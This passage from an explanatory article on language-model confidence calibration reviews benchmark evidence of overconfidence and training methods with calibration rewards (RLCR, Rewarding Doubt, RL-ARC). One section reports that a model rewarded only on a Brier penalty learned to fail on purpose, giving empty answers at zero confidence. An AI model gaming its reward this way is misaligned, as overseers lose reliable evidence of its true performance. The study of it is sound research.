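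The gap is positive on problems harder than average and negative on easier ones. With $\bar{p}$ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the forecaster states about 0.4 on problems with p = 0.2 and about 0.8 on problems with p = 1, even though it has no overall bias towards overconfidence. A forecaster with only a rough impression of each problem's difficulty should behave this way, because the less reliable the impression, the closer the best estimate is to the average. Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu argued in 1994 that random error in judgement can make the same people look both overconfident and underconfident.

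Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Henrik Olsson raised two further objections in 2000. First, bad luck on a test makes the test look harder and the person look more overconfident. Second, confidence must lie between 0 and 1, so on a problem with p near 0, almost any error in confidence has to be upward. When they controlled for both in studies of two-option general-knowledge questions, the hard-easy effect almost disappeared.

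### Eleven models on six question sets

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (May 2026), Noam Michael and three co-authors tested whether language models show the same effect. They registered their analysis plan in advance, which limits picking favourable analyses afterwards, and listed their departures from it. They gave six sets of questions to 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Five were reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3, and six were chat models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

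Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. Averaged over the 11 models, the gap varied widely between question sets.

| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions | 96.2% | 91.0% | −5.2 |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 94.4% | 82.0% | −12.4 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82.0% | 92.4% | +10.5 |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles | 58.6% | 84.0% | +25.5 |
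| LifeEval | Predicting lifespans | 53.4% | 60.6% | +7.2 |
| HaluEval | Judging a supplied answer | 52.1% | 68.9% | +16.8 |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the rest. The gap does not follow difficulty perfectly, since LifeEval has low accuracy but a fairly small gap, and the tasks differ in more than difficulty. In HaluEval, for instance, the models judged answers that the researchers supplied, about half of them deliberately false, so the 52.1% measures the share of true answers rather than the models' skill.

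The logic puzzles, taken from the law school admission test, offer a cleaner comparison because the same questions were easy for some models and hard for others. Four models solved at least 95% of them. Three of these had gaps of 1 to 5 points, and the fourth, o3, was underconfident by 15 points. The other seven models solved 29% to 45%, but their average confidence ranged from 64% to 90%, leaving gaps of 26 to 55 points. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, solved 34% with an average confidence of 89%.

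This result comes from only 86 of the original 230 puzzles. Michael and colleagues kept only questions for which every model gave a usable response. Across the study, they dropped 54 responses in which a model hedged with a phrase such as "I'm not sure". The prompt limited the written explanation to 100 words, which left chat models little room to work through a puzzle.

### LifeEval: changing difficulty and nothing else

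Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary difficulty within a single task. The model receives a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached. It predicts the age at death and states the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the true probability. For a person of sex s who has reached age a, a prediction of k with a margin of r years is right with probability:

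$$p(k, r \mid a, s) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\,q_i(s)$$

Here $S_i$ is the chance of surviving from age a to age i, and $q_i$ is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. A one-year margin covers only three ages, so even the best prediction will probably miss. A 20-year margin for someone who has reached 80 covers almost every possible age at death.

The difficulty of a question is 1 minus the success probability of the best possible prediction. Difficulty is calculated from the life tables, so luck in the models' answers cannot affect it. This avoids one objection raised by Juslin et al., but their objection about the limits of the confidence scale still applies to the hardest questions.

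With a one-year margin, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. With a 20-year margin, average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The true probability rose by 82 points between the two settings but confidence rose by only 46, as in the statistical model with β below 1.

Michael and colleagues also measured the slope of each model's overconfidence against difficulty. If a model chooses nearly the best age, its success probability is about 1 minus the difficulty. A slope of 0 then means confidence falls as fast as the success probability, and a slope of 1 means confidence does not respond to difficulty. The average slope was 0.168 for reasoning models and 0.732 for chat models. Reasoning models therefore lowered their confidence by about 8 points for every 10-point fall in success probability, and chat models lowered theirs by about 3.

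The slope varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996 and an average confidence of 80%, so it stated almost the same confidence whatever the margin. DeepSeek-R1 had a slope of 0.053. The study's chat and reasoning groups also overlapped. Gemini 2.5 Flash, classed as a chat model, had a slope of 0.192, while Claude Sonnet 4, classed as a reasoning model, had a slope of 0.327.

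The models may have memorised the life tables, which are public. Michael and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to look for signs of this in the models' explanations. It found strong evidence in about 71% of responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from o3. Without the suspicious responses, the average slopes were almost unchanged, at 0.197 for reasoning models and 0.728 for chat models, but some reasoning models had only 35 to 45 responses left. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is a more useful check because 692 of its 751 responses remained. Its slope was 0.177, well below the 0.598 of GPT-4o, which had 706 responses left. Memorised tables are therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference between reasoning and chat models.

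LifeEval also separates choosing a good answer from judging how likely it is to be right. The best possible predictions would succeed 56.8% of the time on average. Reasoning models reached 54.2% and chat models 52.8%, so both groups chose nearly the best ages, but only the reasoning models came close to the right probabilities. However, LifeEval questions are hard because of chance, which skill cannot remove, while mathematics problems are hard because of the reasoning they require. That kind of difficulty may be harder for a model to detect than a narrow margin stated in the question.

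### The same questions with and without answer options

*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) made the same questions easier by changing their format. Six models answered 4,326 short factual questions from SimpleQA, first without help and then with the correct answer listed among four options. The results for four of the models show how closely calibration error followed accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy, open | ECE, open | Accuracy, with options | ECE, with options |
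|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 0.450 | 73.4% | 0.037 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20.4% | 0.612 | 65.4% | 0.165 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.5% | 0.750 | 47.4% | 0.320 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.8% | 0.810 | 44.0% | 0.361 |

For each model, ECE fell by about as much as accuracy rose. GPT-4 Turbo gained 45 points of accuracy, and its ECE fell by 0.447. If nearly all of the error was overconfidence, average confidence was close to accuracy plus ECE, or between 77% and 86% for every model in both formats. Stated confidence therefore appears to have hardly changed, while accuracy rose twofold to ninefold.

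A model can also express low confidence by declining to answer. In the open format, GPT-4o gave no definite answer to 7.9% of the questions and a wrong answer to about 57%. Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model from Google, declined to answer 33.3% of the questions but still answered 61% wrongly. When given answer options, every model declined less than 2% of the time. These results come from factual questions, so they are weak evidence of whether a model would decline a mathematics problem after failing to find a proof.

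### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) contains much harder questions. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a data company, collected 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts, and 41% of them are in mathematics. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the paper in Nature that describes the exam, reports accuracy and a root mean square (RMS) calibration error for each model. The RMS error uses the same bins as ECE but squares the gaps before averaging:

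$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so the RMS error is never smaller than ECE for the same bins, and ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. A model's average confidence therefore cannot exceed its accuracy plus its RMS error. The table gives this upper limit for models from the Nature paper and for three 2026 models. The 2026 models' scores come from Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* article, which cites Scale AI.

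| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Ceiling on average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84 | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88 | 93% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 97% |

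If a model always states the same high confidence, its calibration error falls by one point for each point of accuracy it gains. If the error falls faster than that, the model's stated confidence has also dropped. By this standard, OpenAI's models improved the most. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Pro, the error fell by 51 points while accuracy rose by 42. For Anthropic's models, the error fell by 37 points while accuracy rose by 32. For Google's, the error also fell by 37 points, but accuracy rose by 42, so greater accuracy could account for the whole improvement.

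The full leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* shows no general trend towards lower confidence. The 22 entries with accuracy below 10% have a median accuracy of 6.6% and a median calibration error of 81. The 11 entries with accuracy above 30% and a published error have a median accuracy of 40.6% and a median error of 47. Accuracy is 34 points higher in the second group and error is 34 points lower, as would be expected if confidence were constant.

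Models with nearly equal accuracy can have very different calibration errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has an error of 51, while an entry with similar accuracy (46.5%) has an error of 20. Among older entries, Gemini 2.5 Pro has an error of 72 at 21.6% accuracy, and another model has an error of 34 at 20.3%. A model with low accuracy is therefore not necessarily badly calibrated. The most accurate entry with a published error has 54.8% accuracy and an error of 39.

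The best models can now answer many expert questions that were hard for every model in early 2025. On HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions that the exam's creators launched in September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers 80.2% correctly.

Errors in the answer key also affect these figures. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in July 2025 that about 30% of the answers to HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and according to Wikipedia, the exam's team partly replicated the finding. When the key is wrong, a correct and confident answer counts as an overconfident mistake. If the key were wrong on 10% of questions, a model that answered every question correctly with full confidence would have a measured calibration error of 10 percentage points. Key errors matter more as accuracy rises, because they make up a larger share of apparent mistakes.

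### How choosing failed problems creates overconfidence

Humanity's Last Exam includes a short-answer question only if several leading models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if the models did no better than chance. This selection can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident.

Suppose a model faces 1,000 problems of two kinds that it cannot tell apart. Its success probability is 0.9 on 500 of them and 0.3 on the other 500. The model states 0.6 every time, which matches its average success rate, so it is perfectly calibrated on the whole set. A researcher lets the model try each problem once and keeps those it fails. On average, these are 50 of the easier problems and 350 of the harder ones. On new attempts, the model solves an average of 45 of the 50 and 105 of the 350, or 37.5% of the problems kept.

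| Problems | Number | Confidence | Accuracy on new attempts | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Failed on the first attempt | 400 | 60% | 37.5% | +22.5 |
| Solved on the first attempt | 600 | 60% | 75% | −15 |

The researcher's choice of problems produced a gap of 22.5 points without any change in the model. Keeping only problems that the model failed three times in a row would raise the gap to about 30 points, because almost all the remaining problems would be of the harder kind. If the researcher measured accuracy on the same first attempts used to select the problems, the gap would be 60 points, because the model failed all of those attempts.

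The effect on HLE could be large. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to write a question the models would fail, and about 13,000 succeeded. A model that answered most of the other 57,000 correctly could have stated 80% confidence on every submission and been well calibrated overall, yet looked overconfident by almost 80 points on the final exam.

HLE's calibration errors are therefore weak evidence that models are overconfident on expert questions in general, but better evidence that they do not recognise which questions they will fail. A model that did would have reported lower confidence on the questions that passed the filter. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* similarly interprets the high errors as a failure to notice when questions exceed the models' abilities.

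The selection effect should be weaker for models released after the exam, because they were not used to filter its questions. Some of the effect remains, since different models often fail the same questions. The weaker effect may explain part of the improvement over time. A new model that tended to fail different questions would have a smaller calibration error than the models used for filtering, even if its confidence was no better.

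### Three ways to define difficulty

The definition of a "hard" problem matters because of the selection problem. Researchers can define difficulty by human ratings, the share of models that solve a problem, or one model's success rate over repeated attempts. A problem can count as hard under one definition but not another.

Human ratings are easy to understand and do not depend on any model's results, but people and models find different things hard. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built *Humanity's First Exam* from 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam above them. They grouped the prompts into families of four related tasks. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, but on average they succeeded consistently in only 85.8% of the families. Human ratings would put all of these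 prompts in the easy group, including those that are hard for a given model.

A problem's difficulty can be measured by the share of models that solve it, rather than by human opinion. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE) dataset records whether models answered HLE questions correctly. It includes 19 models and 1,792 questions but covers only 39% of the possible model-question pairs, so each question has results from about seven models on average. An average solve rate may also not match any individual model's performance. The law school puzzles had an average solve rate of 58.6%, which suggests moderate difficulty, but none of the 11 models scored between 46% and 95%.

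The definition of difficulty closest to p, a model's probability of solving a problem in one attempt, comes from repeated attempts by that model. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* to build a curriculum that moves a model towards harder problems. They sampled up to 256 answers per problem and recorded k, the number of the first correct attempt. They then averaged k over three runs and sorted the problems into five difficulty levels. The expected value of k is 1/p, so the average k can be roughly converted into a success probability.

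| Level | First correct attempt (k) | Approximate p |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | Close to 1 |
| Medium | 2 to 8 | 0.125 to 0.5 |
| Hard | 9 to 32 | 0.03 to 0.125 |
| Frontier | 33 to 256 | 0.004 to 0.03 |
| Beyond | No success in 256 attempts | Usually below 0.004 |

This scale distinguishes problems that most benchmarks treat alike. A problem with p = 0.02 looks nearly impossible on a single attempt, but the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is $1 - 0.98^{256}$, or over 99%. But the labels are noisy because k depends on luck. The "easy" level requires a correct first attempt in all three runs, and a problem with p = 0.8 has only about a 51% chance of meeting that requirement.

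The best approach for calibration studies is to estimate p from many attempts by the model under test, then measure confidence and accuracy on new attempts. Reusing the same attempts for both brings back the selection effect. If a model has p = 0.5 and a confidence of 0.5 on every problem and makes four attempts at each, it will fail all four on about 6% of them. Those problems will look impossible and its confidence far too high, even though it would solve about half of them on a new attempt.

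### Why these measurements do not identify the cause

Each of the three candidate causes of overconfidence would produce the hard-easy effect. A model whose training did not penalise overconfidence may state 90% confidence on every problem. A model that cannot recognise its errors may state its average success rate on every problem. A model that rarely tries low confidences during training may never learn to use them. In all three cases, confidence falls less than accuracy as problems get harder, so overconfidence grows.

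The difference between reasoning and chat models on LifeEval does not settle which of these explanations is right. Reasoning models owe much of their skill to right-or-wrong rewards, so if those rewards were the main cause, these models should respond less to difficulty than chat models do. They respond more, but the models also differ in size, age, training data and the amount of reasoning they do before answering, and any of these could hide a harmful effect of the reward. Michael and colleagues also mention that training on human preferences may encourage high stated confidence in released models if people prefer answers that sound certain.

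The law school puzzles have a similar limitation. The models that could solve them were mostly well calibrated or underconfident, while those that could not were very overconfident. Limited capacity could explain this, but models that always stated 90% confidence would show the same contrast without any ability to judge their own work. LifeEval comes closest to ruling out a cause. The chat models were overconfident on its hard questions even though their predictions were nearly as good as possible, so an inability to find good answers cannot explain much of their overconfidence in that task. They may have been unable to work out the probabilities, or their training may not have rewarded accurate ones.

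HLE's leaderboard reports accuracy and calibration error but not AUROC, so readers cannot use it to tell a model like Forecaster A from one like Forecaster D.

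## Training experiments that add a calibration reward

A training experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the reward than a comparison of released models does. Researchers train two copies of the same starting model with the same data and algorithm, rewarding one for correctness alone and the other with a reward that also scores confidence. If the second copy is better calibrated, the cause is the reward or something else that changed with it, such as a longer prompt.

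### The RLCR experiments

Damani and colleagues ran the fullest comparison of this kind. They trained one copy of the base version of Qwen2.5-7B under RLVR and another under RLCR, whose reward is in theory highest when the model gives its most probable answer with an accurate confidence. Each copy wrote 32 answers to each question, and GRPO compared their rewards.

The RLCR model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The RLVR model wrote only its reasoning and answer, so at test time the researchers added an unfinished sentence about confidence to the end of its output, and the model completed it with a number.

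Damani and colleagues trained separate models on HotpotQA questions and mathematics problems. A HotpotQA question normally comes with ten paragraphs, two of which contain the facts needed to answer it. The researchers gave each question eight paragraphs, keeping both useful paragraphs for a third of the questions, one for another third and neither for the rest. A model training on these 20,000 questions therefore often has a visible reason for doubt, because evidence is missing. The 15,000 mathematics problems came from the Big-Math collection, and all had numerical answers, which a program can check reliably. The researchers left out problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved more than 70% of the time.

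| Test questions | Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics (three sets) | Before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| | RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Six unfamiliar sets, after HotpotQA training | Before training | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
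| | RLVR | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Five unfamiliar sets, after mathematics training | Before training | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| | RLVR | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| | RLCR | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.60 |

RLCR greatly reduced ECE in every comparison, with similar accuracy. However, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found that RLCR was less accurate than ordinary GRPO on competition problems. RLCR also reduced ECE for two other starting models on HotpotQA, from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for the newer Qwen3-8B.

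The ECE of 0.03 comes from HotpotQA questions with both useful paragraphs in place. On the altered questions, where accuracy was about 45%, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.54 to 0.08, and its AUROC was 0.80. Discrimination was probably better there because missing evidence is a visible sign that an answer may be wrong, and mathematics problems usually have no such sign.

Under Murphy's decomposition, most of the improvement on HotpotQA came from a more accurate average confidence. The Brier score fell from 0.37 with RLVR to 0.21 with RLCR. A forecaster that always stated 0.62, the RLCR model's accuracy, would score about 0.235, so only about 0.025 of the improvement came from telling right answers from wrong ones. In terms of the earlier example, the reward moved the model from Forecaster A to somewhere between B and C.

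The same table only partly supports the claim that RLVR damages calibration. Isha Puri, one of the two lead authors, says in MIT's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* that ordinary reinforcement learning "actively hurts" it. RLVR reduced ECE on HotpotQA and mathematics, because accuracy rose by 17 to 23 points. On the unfamiliar datasets, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46 after HotpotQA training while accuracy barely changed, so the model had become more confident. Part of that rise may be due to prompting, since the researchers used a different prompt to ask the untrained model for its confidence.

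### Remaining error on the hardest question sets

Averages don't show how the remaining error varies with difficulty, so the next table gives results for the models trained on mathematics by question set, from easiest to hardest. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and GPQA contains science questions written by experts. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, and SimpleQA tests factual knowledge.

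| Question set | RLCR accuracy | RLVR ECE | RLCR ECE | RLCR AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 90.1% | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| GSM8K | 89.6% | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| Big-Math | 68.7% | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| MATH-500 | 59.8% | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| GPQA | 43.3% | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| SimpleQA | 12.0% | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

RLVR has the lower ECE on the two easiest sets because the model is almost certain of every answer and nearly always gets these questions right. On GSM8K, its confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.47). Damani and colleagues make the same point about CommonsenseQA in their HotpotQA experiment.

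RLCR's remaining calibration error is mostly underconfidence on the easier CommonsenseQA and mostly overconfidence on the harder SimpleQA. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so overconfidence can add no more to ECE than the share of wrong answers, which is 0.10 on CommonsenseQA. At least 0.24 of the 0.34 ECE there must therefore be underconfidence. Confidence also cannot fall below 0, so underconfidence can add no more than the share of right answers, which is 0.12 on SimpleQA. At least 0.42 of the 0.54 ECE there must therefore be overconfidence.

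These limits also mean that average confidence was at most 76% on CommonsenseQA and at least 42% on SimpleQA. Confidence therefore fell by at most 34 points between the two sets while accuracy fell by 78 points, so the hard-easy effect persisted despite the calibration reward.

These sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, and a model trained on mathematics had no practice in judging its factual knowledge. The RLCR model trained on HotpotQA had a lower ECE on SimpleQA (0.34) at almost the same accuracy, so some of the calibration error reflects the training questions. On GPQA, the ECE of 0.10 looks good, but the confidence carries little information. The Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.43 would give.

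Damani and colleagues also checked whether confidence was consistent across competing answers. They sampled several answers to each question and added up the average confidence in each distinct answer. Only one answer can be right, so the total should not exceed 1. For the HotpotQA-trained RLCR model, the totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often above 1 on unfamiliar questions. Averaging the confidences from several sampled analyses of the same answer improved the Brier score only modestly, so random variation between analyses explains little of the remaining error.

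### Separating the reward from the written analysis

RLCR both scored the model's confidence and made the model write an analysis of its uncertainty. Damani and colleagues separated the effects of these two changes by testing both HotpotQA-trained models with and without the analysis.

| Reward in training | Analysis at test time | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, unfamiliar sets |
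|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | No | 63.0% | 92 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| RLVR | Yes | 62.3% | 224 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| RLCR | No | 61.7% | 113 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| RLCR | Yes | 62.1% | 249 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, switching from RLVR to RLCR lowered ECE by 0.28 without the analysis and by 0.31 with it. Adding the analysis lowered ECE by 0.03 under RLVR and 0.06 under RLCR, so a longer prompt cannot account for most of the improvement.

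The experiment does not show how well a model would do if it trained with the calibration reward but never wrote an analysis. The researchers added or removed the analysis only at test time, so the RLCR model had practised writing analyses throughout training even when it did not write one in the test. The RLVR model had never practised writing them.

### Separate classifiers and unused information

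A developer could instead leave the RLVR model as it is and train a second model to judge its answers. Damani and colleagues trained two such classifiers from Qwen2.5-7B, one to minimise log loss and the other to minimise the Brier score. Each classifier received a question and the RLVR model's full solution, and predicted whether the answer was right. They also trained a linear probe that uses only the RLVR model's final-layer activations.

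| Source of confidence | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the RLVR model | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Classifier with log loss | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Classifier with Brier loss | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| RLCR | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| RLCR after a supervised warm-up | not tested | 0.78 | 0.08 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR discriminated slightly better than the classifiers. On mathematics, the classifiers discriminated clearly better, although the ECEs were equal. The classifiers started from the same model as RLCR, so their advantage did not come from a larger network. A model of this size can evidently detect signs of error in a written solution that RLCR's stated confidence does not reflect. The comparison is inexact because the classifiers assessed the RLVR model's solutions rather than RLCR's. On unfamiliar questions, the classifiers discriminated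 worse than RLCR, with AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.57 against 0.60.

Another test suggests that much of this information lies in the solution itself. Damani and colleagues trained classifiers of three sizes on the altered HotpotQA questions. Some classifiers received RLVR solutions, and others received RLCR outputs that included the analysis but not the confidence. The analysis helped the classifiers with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters but made little difference at 7 billion, presumably because the larger classifier could find the same problems without it.

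The supervised warm-up experiment is the most informative about cause. RLCR's analyses of mathematics problems were often generic and did not refer to particular steps. Damani and colleagues therefore had DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoner, write step-by-step analyses checking 500 solutions from the untrained model. Qwen2.5-7B first learned to imitate these analyses, which contained no confidence scores, and then underwent the usual RLCR training. AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.67 to 0.78.

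Ordinary RLCR training had stopped short of what the model could do. Both runs used the same reward, so neither the reward nor the model's size had limited it to the lower AUROC. The warm-up may have helped the model use knowledge it already had or taught it a new habit of checking, but we can't tell which from the AUROC.

Better discrimination did not always mean a lower ECE. On MATH-500, the warm-up raised AUROC from 0.67 to 0.81, but ECE rose from 0.12 to 0.16. The warm-up also reduced accuracy on unfamiliar questions from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. One extra line in the prompt raised accuracy back to 49.8%. With that line, AUROC on these questions was 0.62, close to the 0.60 of ordinary RLCR, so the benefit of the warm-up was mostly limited to mathematics.

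### Rewarding confidence alone

In theory, a model trained only on a Brier penalty should learn to answer incorrectly on purpose. Damani and colleagues tested this by training their HotpotQA RLVR model further with the Brier penalty as the only reward. Accuracy fell to zero. The model gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which earned a perfect Brier score.

They then applied the same penalty only to the analysis and confidence, so that training no longer acted directly on the reasoning and answer. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53. The Brier score was 0.24, almost exactly what a constant confidence of 0.62 would give, so this model closely resembles Forecaster B. The full RLCR run reached an AUROC of 0.69 with the same scoring rule, so the rule alone does not determine how well a model's confidence separates correct answers from incorrect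 ones. Damani and colleagues suggest that the RLVR model may have been a poor starting point because its outputs had become less varied.

Adding log loss to the correctness reward should also encourage deliberate failure on hard problems. In a small prediction game, the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. It was right 34.4% of the time with the Brier version of the reward. With the log version, it gave an invalid answer with confidence 0 on nearly every question and was never right. But on HotpotQA, the log version reached 59.5% accuracy with no sign of deliberate failure, so training does not always produce the behaviour that the formula rewards most.

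In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) fixed each answer before the model chose a confidence, so the model could not gain by answering badly. Llama 3 8B first answered a factual question, then gave its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. Training rewarded only the confidence, using the log score with a capped penalty because log loss is unbounded.

| Question set | Accuracy after training | ECE before and after | AUROC before and after |
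|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (training task) | 63.1% | 0.346 → 0.023 | 0.586 → 0.859 |
| QAMPARI (separate training run) | 24.8% | 0.532 → 0.082 | 0.605 → 0.695 |
| MedQA (unfamiliar) | 51.6% | 0.448 → 0.115 | 0.508 → 0.665 |
| CommonsenseQA (unfamiliar) | 71.6% | 0.282 → 0.293 | 0.543 → 0.639 |

QAMPARI was the hardest set. Its questions have several correct answers, and the model had to state its confidence in each answer it gave. ECE fell by 0.45 even though about three in four answers were wrong. The model's confidence scores therefore reflected its high overall error rate, but they separated right answers from wrong ones less reliably, as the smaller rise in AUROC shows.

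Among four other models that Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained on TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-3B was the least accurate, at 42%, but its confidence scores were the best at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.907. It was still poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.148.

The baseline in this study was the untrained model, not one trained for correctness, so the results show that training on confidence can correct overconfidence but not that a correctness-only reward caused it. A supervised probe on the model's activations did about as well on TriviaQA, with an ECE of 0.019 and an AUROC of 0.817. The questions called for short answers from memory, with no written reasoning, and recognising an unfamiliar name may be much easier than finding a mistake in a long proof.

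### RL-ARC and confidence in the reasoning

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, extended the calibration reward to the reasoning that leads to an answer. Their model states an answer confidence, $c_a$, and a reasoning confidence, $c_r$, which is its confidence that the reasoning is sound. The reward starts with the RLCR formula and subtracts a further penalty:

$$R = z - (z-c_a)^2 - \begin{cases} 0.4\,(c_a-c_r)^2 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0.15\,c_r^2 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

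The extra term penalises any difference between the two confidences when the answer is right, and high confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. No one checks whether the reasoning was sound, so all the feedback still comes from the final answer.

The extra penalty means that the reward is no longer strictly proper for the answer confidence. If both confidences take their best values on a problem with success probability p, the best answer confidence is:

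$$c_a = \frac{p}{1+k}, \qquad k = \frac{0.4p \times 0.15(1-p)}{0.4p + 0.15(1-p)}$$

This is always slightly below p when p is between 0 and 1. At p = 0.5 it is about 0.47, and the difference never reaches 3 percentage points. RL-ARC therefore has a small built-in bias towards underconfidence.

Lee and Lee trained three models on Big-Math under RLVR, RLCR and RL-ARC, so their study is also an independent test of RLCR on harder problems. The hardest reasoning questions came from AIME, a mathematics competition. The Llama model in the table had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

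| Test and model | Accuracy: RLVR / RLCR / RL-ARC | ECE: RLVR / RLCR / RL-ARC | AUROC: RLVR / RLCR / RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B | 10% / 7% / 13% | 0.89 / 0.57 / 0.45 | 0.35 / 0.54 / 0.64 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B | 43% / 40% / 43% | 0.52 / 0.27 / 0.23 | 0.78 / 0.74 / 0.91 |
| AIME 2024, Llama 8B | 27% / 23% / 17% | 0.65 / 0.58 / 0.62 | 0.57 / 0.96 / 0.88 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B | 33% / 33% / 33% | 0.64 / 0.29 / 0.27 | 0.71 / 0.85 / 0.93 |
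| SimpleQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 14% / 12% / 13% | 0.83 / 0.51 / 0.43 | 0.51 / 0.52 / 0.45 |
| SimpleQA, Qwen3-8B | 10% / 11% / 11% | 0.83 / 0.46 / 0.35 | 0.53 / 0.60 / 0.65 |
| SimpleQA, Llama 8B | 10% / 12% / 10% | 0.84 / 0.52 / 0.28 | 0.51 / 0.62 / 0.65 |

Both calibration rewards reduced ECE in every row, but on these questions it never fell below 0.23. RL-ARC beat RLCR in six of the seven rows. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the difference between 7% and 13% accuracy is two problems, and an AUROC that depends on two right answers is very uncertain. The SimpleQA figures come from 4,326 questions and are much more reliable, though they measure factual recall. On GPQA's 448 questions, Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.05 under RL-ARC, 0.12 under RLCR and 0.42 under RLVR.

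As a control to help show where RL-ARC's advantage came from, Lee and Lee randomly shuffled the trained Qwen2.5-7B model's confidences among its answers. This keeps the overall distribution of confidence but removes any link between confidence and particular answers. On the mathematics sets, average ECE was 0.22 for RLCR, 0.19 for the shuffled confidences and 0.18 for RL-ARC. On unfamiliar tasks, the figures were 0.20, 0.19 and 0.16.

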